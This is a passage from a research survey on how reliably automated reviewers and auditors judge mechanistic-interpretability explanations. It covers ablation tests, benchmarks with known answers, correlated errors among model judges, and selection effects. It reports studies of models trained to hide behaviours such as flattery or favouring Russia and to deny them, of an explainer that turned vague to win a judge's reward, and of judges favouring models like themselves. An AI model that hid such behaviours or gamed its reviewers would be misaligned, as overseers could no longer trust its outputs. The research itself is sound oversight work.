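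A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces an activation with one from any other input, as long as the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the explanation is wrong about what matters, the swaps should make the output worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation instead, after finding even one of causal scrubbing's conditions much harder to satisfy.

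### Effects through an unused pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that outputs its input, *x*. It has three hidden units with values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero in normal use, so only the third carries the signal to the output.

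Suppose the input is 1, and a reviewer patches in the activation from a run with input 5, but only along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the direction carried its input, although neither of the two units normally affects the output.

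Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching along the best direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the cut shrank to 13.5%. They also searched the running total that all layers add to, where earlier work suggested the signal should be. Patching along the best direction there cut the lead by 140.7%, enough to put the wrong name ahead. After the same removal, it still cut the lead by 127.5%.

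In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP direction changed the network's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the lead is a substantial effect for one component, because several components share this job.

Wu and colleagues also applied the removal check to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. Only 20% of the effect survived, so a correct explanation would fail the check. However, their calculation leaves the shortened direction below the unit length that Makelov and colleagues' patching formula assumes. With the length corrected, the whole effect survives, but the same is true of the misleading direction, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The check therefore can't distinguish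 the third unit from the misleading direction in the toy network, though it gave clearly different results for the two places in GPT-2 small.

The two groups largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about what to call it. Wu and colleagues consider such directions real facts about how the network represents information, and they reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since describing the hidden units along different axes can reverse the roles. An automated reviewer could run all these checks, but it would still need a criterion for whether an explanation should include a pathway that works only during an intervention. If a faithful explanation describes what the network computes in normal use, it should leave such a pathway out.

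### Two circuits for the same function

An explanation may match the network's output on every possible input and still not identify the circuit. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. One circuit could compute it as "*a* or *b*, but not both", and another as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

| *a* | *b* | A: *a* or *b* | A: *a* and *b* | B: *a* without *b* | B: *b* without *a* | Output of both |
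|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer can tell the circuits apart only by looking inside them, because their outputs match on every input. When both inputs are 1, both of A's intermediate gates are on and both of B's are off. To check that the output uses these gates, the reviewer can switch off the first gate in each circuit while *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A's output drops to 0, but B's stays the same because its first gate was already off.

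Now suppose a network contains both circuits and outputs 1 if either of them does. Each circuit works perfectly on its own, so each passes a faithfulness test. Switching off just one has no effect, which could suggest that the network uses neither. Only switching off both reveals the redundancy. Wang and colleagues used a similar example to motivate a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and compares the resulting leads. The Mary-and-John circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that made the two leads differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole normal lead. An automated reviewer that tried only random removals would have missed the problem.

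Interventions are less useful for choosing between two descriptions that fit the same activity. Suppose a hidden unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs 1 only when the sum is 1. One description is that the network counts the ones and checks for exactly one. Another is that the unit represents both "or" (at least 1) and "and" (2), and the network outputs 1 when "or" is true and "and" is false. Setting the unit to 0, 1 or 2 gives an output that is consistent with both descriptions.

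In a real network for XOR with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly when run alone, and an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each one as logic gates. The count grew quickly with the size of the network. It would have been higher if they had counted descriptions separately when they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. Leaving these out was sensible, but it required a decision about what counts as the same explanation, which no experiment could settle. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so these tiny networks may exaggerate the problem for language models.

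The problem persists in language models, however. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, and even repeated extractions with equally common words did not match. Yet circuits found with one set of words generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference. A reviewer that compared only the lists of connections would have reported different mechanisms where the evidence suggests there is one. The opposite mistake is also possible, since *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites work in which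 circuits that overlapped heavily still differed in faithfulness.

### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

Published explanations can conflict because of such choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. A third study concluded that both were partly correct but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. A reviewer asked to choose the correct account would have had no good answer. The paper proposes that AI agents trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and that people check the results.

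In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a stricter procedure. Before looking at the test data, researchers should fix the intervention, the measure and a control for each claim. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable in question. Only the difference between their effects counts as evidence:

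specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh used interventions to test whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The models read multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the expert's choice very accurately (*R*² = 0.95), and changing activations along it clearly affected the explanation. A random direction of similar geometry had a smaller effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim that the explanation draws on the expert's choice. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend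 on which option the expert had endorsed.

Under these rules, a failed test means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the information in a way the intervention missed. One test in a fourth model passed, but Eftekharizadeh cautions that the real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the result.

The same procedure could test the claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to. A reviewer could take the head's activation from a sentence where the head attends to "Alice", insert that activation into the sentence about Mary and John, and predict that "Alice" becomes more likely. As a control, the reviewer could insert an activation of similar size from a sentence where the head attends to "Robert". If this raised the probability of "Alice" just as much, the claim would fail the test.

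Fixing the details in advance is especially important for an automated reviewer, because it can easily run many experiments. Two options for each of Miller and colleagues' six choices would give 64 ways to score one circuit. A reviewer that chose among them after seeing the results could probably justify either verdict.

### What the reviewer can settle alone

Once a claim specifies the inputs, the replacement and the measure, an automated reviewer can settle a good deal by experiment. It can test whether head 9.9 affects the output on those sentences, whether a backup takes over, and whether inserting the head's activation from another sentence makes the model predict that sentence's name. It can also choose between two accounts if they predict different results for some experiment and the reviewer runs that experiment. A failed prediction counts against an account more clearly than a successful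 one counts for it, because an account that nobody has proposed might predict the same success.

Before the experiments start, somebody also has to decide whether the explanation should cover how the network determines that a name should come next or only how it selects which name, and how large a mismatch is acceptable. The weight-swap test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* similarly requires deciding how much the output can change before two heads no longer count as doing the same job.

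The most important decision is often how general the claim is meant to be. Head 9.9 also handles acronyms, so "name mover" doesn't describe everything the head does, but it can still describe the head's role in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

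## Measuring an automated reviewer's own error rate

A reviewer that runs its own experiments can still reach the wrong verdict. To measure how often this happens, researchers need explanations they already know to be true or false, and few of these exist for ordinary networks. They can instead build a network around a mechanism chosen in advance, or train an unusual behaviour into a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

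### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early test, used almost no networks. Instead, it generated more than 2,000 functions that stand in for parts of a network. One returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. AI agents ran the functions on inputs they chose and then described each function.

The researchers also tested the LLM judges by giving each one a correct description of a function and three examples, only one of which came from that function, and asking it to pick the matching example. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time for functions that edit text and 95–96% of the time for those involving topics or facts. GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time on the text functions.

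These rates cover only true descriptions, and most of the wrong examples were easy to rule out because they came from randomly chosen functions. Near misses are harder to rule out. When GPT-4 compared descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same function. On the picking test, a description that leaves out the South American exception can still pass eight of the ten items, because only two involve the exception. The agents almost always missed such exceptions, yet they scored slightly higher on functions that had them. On text functions, the GPT-4 agent scored 82% when a judge tested its descriptions, but only 23% when the researchers ran the code it had written for the same functions. Some of that gap may come from the agent writing bad code for functions it had described well.

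### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into a transformer that carries out the program step by step. The mechanism is therefore known, but most of the weights and activations are zero, which makes the network very unlike an ordinary one.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more natural versions by training new transformers so that replacing a component's activation with one from another input had the same effect as the matching change in the original program. They also penalised any effect from components outside the intended circuit. Without this penalty, a network could have met the first requirement while other components did part of the computation, which would have made the answer key wrong.

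The result is a collection of 86 small transformers. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. A circuit-finding program's behavior on the new networks was also closer to its behavior on ordinary ones than its behavior on Tracr's networks was. But each network does only one simple task, and the version of the Mary-and-John circuit has six layers of four heads. Replacing activations with zeros also revealed some effects from outside the intended circuits. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely right, although zeros are an unreliable replacement.

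Gupta and colleagues used the collection to compare circuit-finding programs, and Khan and colleagues used networks of this kind to test agents that write explanations. To test a reviewer on the same networks, a researcher could give it each true description and a false one that swaps the roles of two components, then count how often it rejects the true description or accepts the false one. Good results might not carry over to ordinary networks, as happened with Khan and colleagues' best agent.

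### Hidden behaviours

Researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a large model, though they can't build one from a short program. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

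With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

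A run could count as successful despite nine false accusations, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate. It also tests whether an agent can identify what a model does, which is only part of explaining how the model does it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the kind of narrow training used to create these behaviours changes a small, easily readable part of a model's activations, so behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

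Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested behaviours that nobody had implanted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers' agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers counted a claim that an edit affects a behaviour as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The claim that renaming the inputs affects the error therefore counts as true. The false claims were plausible because the agent had considered them worth testing.

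Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that reads activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations). None of them improved the predictions. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but NLA explanations included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

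All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with implanted behaviours. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs helped agents trace the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Implanting may not be the only reason for the contrast, because predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from discovering a secret. Even so, success on implanted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool will help with natural ones.

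### When more training makes a tool worse

A tool's results on such tests can also change during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. In one of the paper's auditing tests, the NLA described activations from books written between 1700 and 1920, and a judge used the descriptions to work out the period.

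In another test, the judge had to determine from the NLA's descriptions whether a misleading cue had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. The model received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, the square had not. The test included 438 cases of each kind.

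Across 12 training runs, every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the historical-period score fell, and so did the score on a simpler test of whether the NLA mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The black-square score stayed about flat. The NLAs still kept getting better at helping to rebuild the activation, which was what their training rewarded, so a researcher who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

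Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding an activation gradually displaced details useful to an auditor. The flat score may have a different cause, since the activations might contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. Their results are for one small model, and some of the tests won't work on stronger ones. For example, the historical-period test is meant to find knowledge that a model has but can't report, but Claude Opus 4.8 can usually tell the period just by reading the text.

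### Base rates

Even with reliable error rates, a user needs to know what share of explanations are faithful to judge how far to trust an accepted one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are faithful, and a reviewer correctly judges 80% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones. It accepts 160 faithful explanations and 160 unfaithful ones (20% of 800), so half of the explanations it accepts are unfaithful.

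In general, the share of accepted explanations that are faithful is

share = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

where *π* is the share of all explanations that are faithful, *s* is the share of faithful ones the reviewer accepts, and *f* is the share of unfaithful ones it accepts. If the reviewer becomes 95% accurate on unfaithful explanations, it accepts only 40 of them, and 80% of accepted explanations are faithful. If it instead becomes perfect on faithful explanations and doesn't improve on unfaithful ones, the share rises only to 56%. When most explanations are unfaithful, the rate of false acceptances matters most.

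Adding a second reviewer with the original 80% rates, and requiring both to accept, can have the same benefit. If their errors are independent, both accept 128 faithful explanations (64% of 200) and 32 unfaithful ones (4% of 800), so 80% of accepted explanations are again faithful. If they always err on the same explanations, the share stays at 50%.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two reviewers both accept a false claim as

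*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their rates of accepting false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The same reasoning works for true claims. Applied to the 1,000 explanations, it gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Faithful, both accept | Unfaithful, both accept | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 136 | 64 | 68% |
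| 0.39 | 140 | 82 | 63% |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 50% |

### How often models share errors

The two middle rows use correlations from real models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, and the errors in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.25. The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

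*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With *k* = 9 judges and an error correlation of *ρ* = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges, *n*, is about 2.2. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. However, the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the items. Some shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

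Models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of 71 models were both wrong on a question with three wrong options, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using more accurate models may not improve a panel.

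Models' errors may be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on people. That comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, and forecasters also share some error whenever an unlikely event happens.

Choosing a second reviewer from another company, a common precaution, doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between these classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

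The second reviewer's accuracy matters more than its correlation with the first. In the example of 1,000 explanations, the same drop in correlation would reduce the number of unfaithful explanations that both reviewers accept from 78 to 65. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that accepts only 5% of unfaithful explanations would reduce that number to 33.

Shared errors also lead judges to favour models like themselves. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Any model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it, so less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If one model writes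 explanations and a similar one reviews them, the reviewer is likely to miss the writer's usual mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each reviewer separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "ablating head 9.9 lowers the right name's score on this sentence" and "ablating head 9.9 does not lower it". If two reviewers accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. On three of the datasets, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

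### Selecting the best-scoring explanation

Error rates measured on typical explanations can be badly misleading when a system generates many explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, because the reviewer has often overrated that explanation more than any other.

Suppose 20% of the candidates for a feature are faithful, and the reviewer gives each of those 8 out of 10. It gives most unfaithful ones 4, but 5% of them happen to trigger a flaw in its scoring and get 10. If 8 is the pass mark, this reviewer is right on every faithful explanation and on 95% of unfaithful ones, which is better than any reviewer in the examples above. Yet selection eventually defeats it:

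| Candidates for the feature | Average winning score | Chance that the winner is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 61% |
| 20 | 9.1 | 44% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2% |

A few extra candidate explanations help because the set is more likely to include a faithful one. After that, each new candidate mainly adds another chance of triggering the reviewer's flaw. The winning score keeps rising, so the problem can't be detected from the scores. A second reviewer with the same flaw would also give the unfaithful winner a 10.

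Rewriting one explanation until its score improves is also selection, as when Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent devoted 45 attempts to rewording. Training on a reviewer's scores has a similar effect on every explanation the system writes. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA an extra reward throughout training for claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged accurate. The NLA made fewer false claims, but mostly by becoming vaguer, even though the judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit. For a passage about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named two universities, both wrong, while the one trained with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement".

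The researchers got better results when they added the reward only for a final 50 steps. The claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The only clear loss was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they inserted into the activations. Limiting how hard a system optimises for a reviewer's score can therefore preserve some of the score's value.

There is less reason to select explanations for persuasiveness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its other answers. For example, a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly should also say that penguins can fly. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

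### What a validation study should report

A study that claims an automated reviewer can recognise faithful explanations should report at least the following.

- *Known answers.* The study should say how the researchers know which explanations are true. The false ones should include near misses, such as a correct circuit with two heads' roles exchanged. Agreement with experts, the main evidence for MechEvalAgent, is not enough because the experts can be wrong too.
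- *Both error rates, with the number of cases.* If a reviewer accepts 5 of 100 unfaithful explanations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. In the example of 1,000 explanations, that is the difference between about 92% and 64% of accepted explanations being faithful.
- *Controls.* These include shuffled explanations, explanation-free rules and, for audits, models with no hidden behaviour.
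- *Repeated runs.* The study should show how often the verdict on the same explanation changes, and how the researchers combined the verdicts.
- *Unfamiliar cases.* The reviewer should face mechanisms and networks that were not in its training data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to spot false claims that two models both accept, and its AUC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to about 0.65 on new ones.

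If people will use the reviewer to choose among many candidate explanations, the study should also measure how often the chosen explanations are faithful, with as many candidates as people will use in practice.
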